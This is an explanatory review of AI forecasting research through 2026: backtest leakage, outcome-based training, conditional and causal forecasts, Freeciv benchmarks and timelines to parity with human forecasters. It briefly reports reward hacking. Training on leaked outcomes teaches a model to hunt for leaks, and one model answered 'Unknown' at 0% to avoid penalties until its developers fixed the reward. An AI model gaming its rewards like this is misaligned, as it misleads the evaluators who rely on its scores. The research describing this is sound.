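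The live test rules out leakage, but it is too small to show whether the system beats the market. If the difference between the system's score and the market's typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, the standard error over 64 questions would be about 0.019, nearly twice the system's lead of 0.011. Detecting a lead that small would take about 1,500 markets. The test also compared the system only with market prices, so the claim that it matches superforecasters rests entirely on the backtests.

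### Safer backtests

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search engines with saved copies of the web. FutureSearch built such a system in 2025. It returned only pages saved before the questions resolved, but it chose among them using Google's current ranking, so hindsight could still affect which pages a model saw.

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) uses a stored collection of documents that testers can replay as of different dates. It covers 230 events held back from training, with several forecasts of each event on every date. It hides both market prices and outcomes. Because the conditions stay the same, a developer can compare two versions of an agent without wondering whether one found a leak.

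Another method, from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), breaks the model's explanation of a forecast into separate claims and tries to date each one. The paper's system, TimeSPEC, then builds the forecast only from claims it can trace to before the cutoff. This should stop a model from citing a later election result. It is harder to tell whether it stops a model from leaning towards an answer it has partly memorized, because the explanations in Li and colleagues' experiment showed so little sign of leaked knowledge.

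Even with saved pages, a model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. The test questions therefore have to resolve after that data ends, so part of the archive is useless for testing each new model.

### How a model learns from outcomes

In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model reads a question and some news, reasons, and gives a probability. A program scores the probability against what happened, and the score is the model's reward. Training then makes reasoning that led to high rewards more likely.

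Most of these projects use a method called GRPO, which has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers. Suppose four attempts give 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.81, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.09, which average 0.475. The last two scores are lower, and so better, than the average, so training makes the reasoning behind those two attempts more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

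A single outcome can push training in the wrong direction. If the true chance was 20%, the second attempt was the best forecast, yet training discouraged it. These errors average out over thousands of questions, because a model gets its best average Brier score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that this still holds for agents that gather their own evidence on a series of dates, as long as no outcomes leak. If outcomes do leak, training rewards the model most for finding the leaks, so it gets better at finding them.

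Training can also leak answers in a way that testing doesn't, because the model learns from one question before it attempts the next. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the earlier primaries. Putting the questions in date order avoids this, but doesn't give the model proper practice at forecasting events further ahead.

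The choice of score affects what the model learns. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained on several scores, using 965 questions held back for testing. The model trained on the log score got the best log score and the best calibration. The one trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score and was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. Platt scaling can't improve that ranking, so training seems to do more than correct overcautious probabilities.

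### Mantic, Lightning Rod and OpenForecaster

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, Mantic describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?". Mantic, whose bot has done well in the Metaculus Cup, used Thinking Machines' training service. Mantic's research agents gathered the news for each question beforehand. The model then answered each question eight times, with the Brier score as its reward, which Mantic found more stable than the log score.

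Mantic tested the model on questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament, using a log score that gives 0 to constant 50% forecasts and 100 to perfect foresight. Always answering 18.8%, the share of such questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, just above Gemini 3 Pro's. The probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome rose from 65% to 69%, equivalent to about 5 points on Metaculus's head-to-head score. Without Mantic's research and tools, training raised the log score by only 3 points instead of 7.

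The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Training may have leaked information about the test's outcomes, because the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and some were newer than the test questions. In training on a question from autumn 2025, the model read and reasoned about news from that time, and it may have retained something about how events in the spring had turned out. Mantic says that the model had not seen the test questions, but doesn't say whether it removed training questions from after the test began. A few thousand short exercises probably teach a model much less news than its original training does, but the whole gain is only 7 points, so even a small leak could account for part of it.

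Lightning Rod has trained smaller models in much the same way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 14-billion-parameter model matched or beat OpenAI's o1 and returned over 10% in simulated trading on Polymarket. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), that model trained on about 110,000 questions but only read information that others had collected for it. The company's later Foresight-32B had a Brier score of 0.179 on Metaculus questions held back from training, compared with 0.211 for an ordinary model about seven times its size.

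OpenForecaster, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), answers questions with no list of possible answers, such as who will win a prize. Its developers made it by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 questions that an LLM had written from news stories and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On open-ended questions, the model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right. When the Brier score was the only reward, it could answer "Unknown" with a probability of 0% without being penalized. The developers therefore added a reward for correct answers, after which the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

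The quality of the questions mattered as much as their number. *Curating the Future*, a later paper on the same project, reports that training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse. To limit leakage, the developers took both the questions and the search results from a fixed news archive. They tested the model on events from May to August 2025.

The newest projects train models to search as well as to forecast. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a small model search the web, with filters against leaked answers, while it trained on more than 2,100 past Polymarket questions. Training cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast and improved its calibration by 30–40%. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about a twentieth of the cost. A lead of 0.002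 on so few questions means little, but a model this cheap can be useful without being more accurate.

### Whether the gains hold on live questions

The best live evidence comes from Lightning Rod, whose Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench's tournament board in July 2026, with a Brier Index of 67.7 to the superforecasters' 69.3 (Lightning Rod, 2026). ForecastBench's test could not distinguish the two scores. Foresight-v3 runs on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), so it needs far less computing power than the much larger systems it competes with. Lightning Rod's Foresight-32B had earlier ranked first on sports questions in Prophet Arena, another live benchmark.

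These rankings show that a model trained on past questions can forecast well, but not how much the training contributed. There is less evidence for the other trained models. When Mantic published its post, all its tournament results had come from models without this training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that nobody had yet tested a model trained on questions made from news, such as OpenForecaster, in expert tournaments or with real money.

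Models can also be trained on live questions instead of past ones. In *FutureWorld*, agents search for evidence on questions that are still open and are rewarded when the questions resolve. This removes the risk of leaked outcomes but reintroduces the delay that past questions avoid. If a question takes three months to resolve, the model can't learn from it until then.

A developer could measure the value of training by entering two versions of the same model in a live tournament, one with the training and one without, and giving both the same research. The difference between their scores would be free of leakage and wouldn't depend on who else had entered. Metaculus's bot tournaments have about 300 questions a season, so a gain as large as the one Mantic measured might show up within a season or two.

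## Conditional questions, distant futures and AI progress

Nearly all the evidence that AI systems forecast well comes from questions that resolve within months under written rules. Contest organisers can score these questions quickly, but the answers are often not what decision-makers need. De Neufville points out that the probability of one outcome on its own is more useful to researchers who study accuracy than to someone deciding what to do. A finance minister who hears that a recession has a 30% chance also needs to know why, and whether a tax cut would make it 20% or 35%. Other decisions depend on events that are decades away or have no precedent.

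AI systems readily answer such questions, but there is much less evidence that their answers are any good.

### Conditional forecasts

To answer a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows why policymakers want these estimates. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at a median of 0.3%. Their median rose to 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. A government could use this increase to decide in advance which results from tests of LLMs should lead to stricter safeguards.

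People made those forecasts. In late 2025 FRI tested whether AI systems could do the same, and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander, who heard about the test from FRI staff, writes that the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. He gives no scores and doesn't name the models, so it is hard to say how large the gap was or whether newer models have closed it. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether AI is now better or worse at this than an average smart person, but they thought it was still worse than top superforecasters. FRI expects better measurements in a few months.

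The result fits the first round of ForecastBench, where models did especially badly on questions about pairs of events. Conditional questions are closely related to these, because the chance of B given A is the chance of both divided by the chance of A. If A has a 20% chance and both together have a 10% chance, then B has a 50% chance given A. If a model has the chance of A right but puts the chance of both at 14%, it gets 70%, so a four-point error in the chance of both becomes a 20-point error in the chance of B given A.

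A model's forecasts can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 25% chance that a share will rise by more than 5% and a 30% chance that it will rise by more than 10%. If each bet pays $1, someone could buy the first from the model for 25 cents, sell it the second for 30 cents, and make at least 5 cents whatever the share did. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit of this kind from models' forecasts of stock returns. The models were substantially incoherent, more so when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. The method doesn't need outcomes, so it can also check forecasts that nobody will be able to score for decades, but forecasts that pass can still be inaccurate.

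Telling a model to reason through conditional odds doesn't necessarily help either. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a superforecaster wrote a prompt telling models to do this on ordinary questions, and it worsened their Brier scores by 0.023.

Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. According to FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the company's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run to keep the two answers consistent. If it gives 60% with the condition and 30% without, for example, the overall chance has to lie between those figures. The guide tells users that two nearly identical answers show that the condition doesn't matter. They could also mean that the model failed to take the condition into account, and the guide offers no accuracy figures to help users tell which.

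Such figures are hard to collect from real events. A forecast of what happens if A occurs can be scored only if A occurs. If a tester asks 500 questions whose conditions each have a 20% chance of being met, only about 100 can be scored. And when a tester compares forecasts with and without A, only one of the two can be scored, because a country can't both raise its interest rate and leave it unchanged.

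### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision maker what a choice would cause. In Alexander's example, someone who asks whether the economy will be worse if the opposition wins an election usually wants to know whether the opposition would harm the economy. But voters often turn to the opposition because the economy is already bad.

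Suppose there is an even chance that the economy will be weak before the election. The opposition has an 80% chance of winning if it is weak and 20% if it is sound. A weak economy has a 70% chance of still being bad a year later, and a sound one has a 20% chance of turning bad, whoever wins. Those assumptions give these probabilities:

| | Economy bad a year later | Economy good a year later |
|---|---|---|
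| Opposition wins | 30% | 20% |
| Government wins | 15% | 35% |

If the opposition wins, the chance of a bad economy is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the government wins, it is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, but the winner makes no difference to the economy. If a coin toss decided who took power, the chance of a bad economy would be 45% whichever side won. A voter who read the forecasts as causal would wrongly conclude that the opposition doubles the risk.

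In July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggested asking the AI for the causal answer, even though nobody could grade it afterwards. The experts Alexander later consulted weren't keen on this and proposed adding more variables, such as the state of the economy before the vote, and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company does something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works.

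The method depends on choosing the right variables. Leaving out the weak economy produces the false effect in the table. Adding the new government's budget could hide a real effect, since the budget may be how the winner changes the economy. A model would also need to keep 1,024 probabilities consistent, which Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest would be difficult.

### Replaying a game with one change

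FRI uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer players build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what would have happened, which they can't do with an election.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version of FRI's benchmark. Models read a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps, and forecast what will happen between turns 90 and 270. One question asks whether a civilization called Komi, which has 19 cities, will have more than 25 by turn 240. The design covers ordinary forecasts, conditional forecasts based on how often events occur together across many games, and causal forecasts about a game the researchers have altered. The researchers haven't released the second part, so the benchmark can't yet compare all three types of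 forecast.

The ordinary questions were hard for the models. Nine models had Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. They answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so they hadn't misread the reports.

For the causal questions, Lee and colleagues switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change. But Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the nine, did badly with the switch to a republic, scoring 0.360, compared with 0.169 on the ordinary version and 0.165 with an "if" clause that changed nothing. The model must have drawn the wrong conclusions from the change itself, since the "if" wording evidently didn't hurt its forecasts. Lee and colleagues present these trials only as demonstrations.

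*CivWorldBench*, a larger study by another group, found a pattern that may explain the bad score. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds. They made eleven kinds of change, compared each altered game with an unaltered copy, and included placebo changes that should have had little or no effect. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but nearly all got its size so wrong that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. For example, if a change adds 100 gold to a treasury and a model predicts 250, its error is 150, while a forecast of no effect would be off by 100.

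The models generally overreacted, moving their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real changes. Skill at ordinary forecasting didn't guarantee skill at the other tasks. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities such as treasuries, but did worse than chance at working out which civilizations were aggressive or keen on trade. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better with tools and a manual on the game's rules and regularities, and then beat the forecast of no effect, so some of the weakness seems to come from not knowing how the game works.

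Models know far more about economics and politics than about Freeciv, so they might judge a real policy's effects better. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike people. Alexander argues that the real world may be harder to forecast overall, but with the same gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. That is plausible but untested. If the overreaction carries over to real policies, an AI adviser would tend to exaggerate the effect of whatever policy its user asked about.

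### Forecasts for 2040 and beyond

The two AI forecasts of the chance of halving colds by 2040 were 7% and 8.8%, both within a human superforecaster's range of 5–10%. Alexander found this encouraging, and it suggests that the AI systems weren't making a bizarre mistake that a person would have spotted.

The three forecasters could easily share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their errors were independent. FutureSearch called halving colds an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If the other two forecasters also assumed that AI wouldn't greatly speed up medicine, and it does, all three forecasts are too low for the same reason.

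Waiting until 2040 won't help much in judging between the two forecasts. A 7% chance that colds will have halved by then implies a 93% chance that they won't have, and a 20% chance implies 80%, so if they haven't halved, that one result will hardly separate the forecasts. Testers would need results from many long-range questions, and most of those on ForecastBench are still open.

Nobody knows how well accuracy over a few months predicts accuracy over decades, even for human forecasters. FRI set up a long-run tournament partly to find out. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that researchers will compare the participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, so the full answer is more than two decades away.

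Freeciv, a strategy game, gives a quicker but cruder indication. In FRI's study, the nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. The second score is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models were also poor at allowing for disasters. At the longest ranges, the actual treasury figure fell below their 10th-percentile forecast about half the time, rather than 10% of the time.

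The systems disagree more when there are no precedents to look up. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced AIRO, a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the chance of catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. For a catastrophe caused by AI, their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Experts who answered a similar question said 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a fivefold difference.

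AIRO also includes conditional forecasts. When the models assumed that AI capabilities in six months would be higher than expected, at a level they gave a one in four chance of being exceeded, their risk estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. As in the election example, this increase doesn't measure how much risk faster progress would cause, because whatever speeds up AI, such as a race between countries, might also raise the risk in other ways.

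*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures at all, because human extinction through AI is too unlike the industrial revolution, past accidents or anything else in history for them to supply a base rate. This is a strong argument against treating 6% as a measurement, but a weaker one for ignoring such estimates altogether. A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and that decision implies a rough view of how likely it is.

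Alexander ran into the problem himself. He asked the two commercial systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by checks on data centres. People in his movement are spending heavily to bring about such a treaty. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He decided that these systems aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that seriously conflicted with his views. Both reactions are reasonable, because nobody has shown that the systems can forecast such a treaty, but a person who trusts them only when their forecasts match his views can't learn anything from them.

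### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems before the end of the year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

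One such miss proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. But there are many others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
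| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

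Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. The heads of AI companies came closest but were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

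Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Forecasters' underestimates have mainly been about what AI can do.

Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also underestimated growth in the early part of a steep curve. If a score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more periods, but someone who expects another two percentage points each time will forecast 10%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

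Some experts told Alexander that there is no anomaly to explain, and the misses may indeed count for less than they seem to. Test scores, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete all depend on how fast AI improves. If forecasters in early 2025 reasonably gave the faster trend a 25% chance of continuing, and it did continue, their forecasts would have been too low on all these measures at once. Todd's table would then count one surprise several times. This could explain a single period, but Alexander says the underestimates recur every year, and bad luck is a less believable explanation for repeated misses in the same direction.

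Good forecasting habits may also work badly on questions about AI progress. Starting from base rates and putting extra weight on the status quo helps on most tournament questions, but when a quantity doubles every few months, it makes forecasts too low every time. Trusting the trend would correct this, but that has limits too. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, says that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking trend lines seriously. *What 2026 Looks Like*, one of the best known of these forecasts, was largely right about technology, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but its political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo expects the future of AI to depend more and more on politics and economics, where there are fewer smooth trends to extend.

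There is less evidence about AI forecasters than about people, because Todd scored only human forecasts. Contests between the two can't fill this gap, since they measure only relative accuracy. If superforecasters and an AI system both give an event a 5% chance and it happens, they tie, even though both score badly.

### From forecasts to decisions

Someone has to choose the question before an AI system can answer it. Hatch writes that "a forecast is only as good as the question behind it", and that no leaderboard measures skill at asking good questions. A company deciding whether to build a factory abroad might ask whether tariffs will exceed 20% by June. If its product is likely to get an exemption, even a perfect forecast of tariffs would mislead the company.

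In 2025, AI systems weren't much help in writing forecasting questions. Adler (2025), who writes such questions for a living, describes trying to get leading LLMs to write sound ones in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*. The models he tried are now about a year old. Cheap AI forecasts also make the choice of question less critical than it was. De Neufville thinks this could be their greatest benefit, because someone who can't afford to convene a team of experts for every alternative can ask an AI system about dozens of them.

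The most direct evidence on whether the answers lead to better decisions again comes from Freeciv. Li, Yu and colleagues had one model play the game and gave it advice from other models at selected points in 36 worlds. Compared with letting the player review its own plan, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score by 1.40 points and advice from Claude Opus 5 by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi K3 was the best of the advisers at ordinary forecasts. In one game, the player treated a conditional chance of losing a city as a certainty. Advice from Claude Opus 5 corrected the mistake and led the player to spend its remaining gold on one well-fortified defender, which saved two cities. In another, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol led the player to raise taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

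Apart from trading, there are few documented cases of governments or companies basing decisions on AI forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions that Google DeepMind consulted human superforecasters about the risks of one of its models, but its examples for AI are predictions. It predicts that businesses will ask AI forecasters how much a new product would earn, and that defence analysts will quote AI forecasts in support of a new fighter jet. Its author doubts that better forecasts will improve public policy, because governments already ignore expert consensus.

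Harford worries about what would happen if people did rely on AI forecasts, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, and the most powerful companies in the world control the systems that would produce it. A forecast could have this effect without any bad intent. If donors read that the treaty on AI has a 1% chance and stop funding the campaign for it, the chance falls, and the forecast looks more accurate than it was.

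Harford also thinks that much of the value of forecasting lies in doing it. Scenario planning brings experts and decision makers together to think systematically about what might happen. Research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who buys a forecast for $8 gets neither benefit. An organisation could keep some of both by having its staff write down their own probabilities and reasons before they see the AI system's, and then argue about the differences.

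## When AI would catch up, and whether it will pull ahead

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues compared two guesses from a recent podcast about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, the statistician known for his election forecasts, expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Nine months later, FRI reported parity on ForecastBench, so Cowen was much closer, at least for short-term, yes-or-no questions.

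It is harder to predict whether AI will go on to do much better than people, because nobody knows how much it is possible to improve on today's best forecasters.

### Three routes to a date

Bastani and colleagues plotted models' scores against their release dates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had 0.101. They estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 points a year. If that trend continued, models would match the superforecasters' score of 0.081 in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

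They also drew separate trend lines for the two types of question, which showed AI catching up in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions. Both dates are earlier than the combined one, probably because OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, so no single model had the best score on both.

Cassi's system, the best of those that reached parity in July, could search for news, unlike the models whose progress FRI had plotted.

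Metaculus draws a different trend line, based on a leaderboard of its simple bots, which run the major models on most of its open questions. It converts the bots' head-to-head results into a skill score, with GPT-4o set at zero. It counts only each model's first year of forecasts, because models tend to get worse as their training data goes out of date.

Among models released by the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on Metaculus's leaderboard, at 19.5. The Community Prediction was at 22.4 and the Pros were at 36.0. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, plain models would close the 16.5-point gap with the Pros in about 18 months. Counting from Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, that would be about June 2027, the date Metaculus published.

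In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander expected specialized systems to match the Pros around January 2027. He extended Metaculus's trend line to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for a good scaffold. That put the best systems at about 31 and the Pros at 36, a gap that would take about six months to close.

Subtracting nine months from Metaculus's own date would give September 2026. Alexander was reading a graph, and his figures imply that the best plain model was at about 23 in July, while Metaculus's line implies about 26. That three-point difference moves the date by four months, even though it is smaller than the margin of error on most individual Pros' averages.

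| Prediction | What it covers | Predicted date | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | AI and top human forecasters | 10–15 years | |
| Cowen | AI and top human forecasters | 1–2 years | |
| FRI, October 2025 | LLMs and the 2024 superforecasters, overall | November 2026 | FRI reported likely parity in July |
| FRI, October 2025 | Dataset questions only | June 2026 | Parity in May |
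| FRI, October 2025 | Market questions only | March 2026 | An AI system first ranked higher on 29 June |
| Metaculus | Plain models and Pros | June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Alexander, July 2026 | Specialized systems and Pros | About January 2027 | Gap in the summer match too small to detect |

The FRI and Metaculus dates differ partly because the two organizations compare AI with different human forecasters. FRI's superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, whereas Metaculus's Pros are still forecasting. Metaculus also asks numerical and multiple-choice questions, on which the Pros have tended to lead by more.

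In November, Alexander predicted that even plain models such as ChatGPT and Claude would match top human forecasters by the end of the year, about six months earlier than Metaculus's line implied.

In a survey FRI published in February 2026, respondents gave later dates for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Those answers may still prove right, because tying the score doesn't count as beating it. One superforecaster in the survey expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard".

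### What a straight line assumes

In a straight-line projection, models improve by the same number of points every year, which can't continue indefinitely. If they improved by 0.016 points a year from GPT-4.5's score, they would reach a Brier score of zero, or perfect foresight, in 2031.

A curve that flattens out can also fit the same data. A straight line through GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 around the middle of 2026. If 0.06 of the score is error that nobody can remove, and models keep removing the same share of the rest each year, a curve through the same two scores doesn't reach 0.081 until the middle of 2027.

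The assumed floor of 0.06 is only an illustration, but it delays parity by a year. It would make a much bigger difference after parity, because the straight line soon puts AI well ahead of people, while the curve never falls below 0.06.

### The argument for a ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to such a limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Calculating speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess, but they argue that much of the remaining error in forecasting comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

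An AI system that always gave the true chance of an event could expect a Brier score only 0.01 better than that of a person who was typically off by ten percentage points. That is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. If an event has a true chance of 30%, for example, a forecaster who says 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and one who says 40% can expect 0.22.

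Nobody can observe the true chance of a one-off event, because either outcome is compatible with a 30% or a 40% chance. Researchers have to infer the ceiling on accuracy from how much scores improve as methods get better.

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters, because he thinks forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He relies on a 2010 study he co-authored, which he describes in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). The study compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only slightly more accurate.

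Alexander's August reply, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, puts the markets' advantage at about 3% for sports and 6% for films. He argues that sport is a poor guide to politics because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, prediction markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's Pros beat it by about 0.13, so world events must be more predictable than sport.

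Reeves and his co-authors tested part of this objection by looking only at football games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. One betting market's typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model based on the teams' records, so the market's advantage was still small.

However, a small gap between two methods doesn't prove that both are near the limit of what can be predicted. A betting market and a table of past results draw on much of the same information. The study shows that the traders' additional information barely improved their forecasts, but someone with better information might still have forecast more accurately than both.

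Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives another reason to expect a limit. Governments and companies, unlike the weather, react to what others do. If one country moves troops to a border, for example, its neighbor may do the same, which changes the chance of an attack. More computing power can't entirely remove this uncertainty.

### How better research can lower the limit

What looks like chance may partly be missing information. Suppose 100 governments each seem to have a 30% chance of falling this year. On what is publicly known, the best expected Brier score is 0.21. A system that reads local newspapers and parliamentary records discovers that half of the governments have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance. Its expected score is

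(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17

The research has lowered the limit by 0.04, twice GPT-4.5's deficit in 2025. As Narayanan and Kapoor could point out, a team of people with good search tools can in principle find the same records. But the team would have to find them for all 100 governments, and the Pros have three days per question.

The 2026 matches between Pros and bots provide some evidence that neither side has reached the limit of accuracy. The two teams were about equally accurate overall but often gave different probabilities for the same event, and at most one of those probabilities can equal the event's true chance. When two equally accurate forecasters typically disagree by ten percentage points, the average of their forecasts has a Brier score 0.0025 better than either's. Forecasts can therefore be more accurate than the Pros', though this calculation guarantees only a small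 improvement.

Alexander tried to estimate the total room by asking how far AI would get if it improved on people by as much as some earlier advances had improved on what came before:

| Earlier advance | Implied limit for AI on Metaculus's scale | Average AI forecast for events that happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
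| Chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

He puts the Pros at 35 and a perfect score at 100, and gives a 70% chance that AI will get far ahead of the best people.

He admits that these limits are very rough guesses, and they can't be taken literally for yes-or-no questions. He puts constant 50% forecasts at −20. Under Metaculus's log score, a perfect forecast on a yes-or-no question beats a 50% forecast by 100 × ln(1/0.5), or about 69 points. Perfect forecasts on such questions would therefore score about 49, lower than all three of his estimates. Numerical questions allow larger gains.

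Even with a low ceiling on accuracy, AI could answer far more questions than people can. Alexander imagines hundreds of AI agents betting on every question, including those ordinary users submit. Even if each forecast were no better than a Pro's, people could get forecasts on thousands of local or personal questions that nobody would pay a Pro to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still be right, because it concerns only accuracy.

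### What results would settle it

A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would use geopolitical questions and let the human team use simple tools. They admit they don't know how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. Organisers could apply Platt scaling to both sides' forecasts before comparing them, so that a bot couldn't win just by being better calibrated.

If bots kept gaining on the Pros by 0.9 points a month, they would lead by about 11 points a year after drawing level. Judging by the spread of results in the two 2026 matches, detecting a lead that large would take between 20 and 70 questions, so one match of about 100 would be enough. If forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling, the bots should instead stay within a few points of the Pros season after season. Three matches would be enough to measure a constant gap to within about 2 to 4 points.

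Alexander expects to have a good idea of the answer by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028. The first date looks early, since the matches have only just become close, but the second is realistic.

So far the matches fit either view. Wilson found that the bots' gain of about one point between spring and summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). At 0.9 points a month, they would have gained about 3.6 points over those four months. The standard error of the change was also about 3.6, so the summer result is no real evidence that progress has slowed.

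Even a long plateau in scores wouldn't prove that the remaining error is due to chance. Developers might run out of good training questions, or models might repeat mistakes that are common in the human writing they learn from. The evidence for such a limit would be stronger if systems built in very different ways all stopped at the same score, and if combining their forecasts with human ones didn't improve accuracy.

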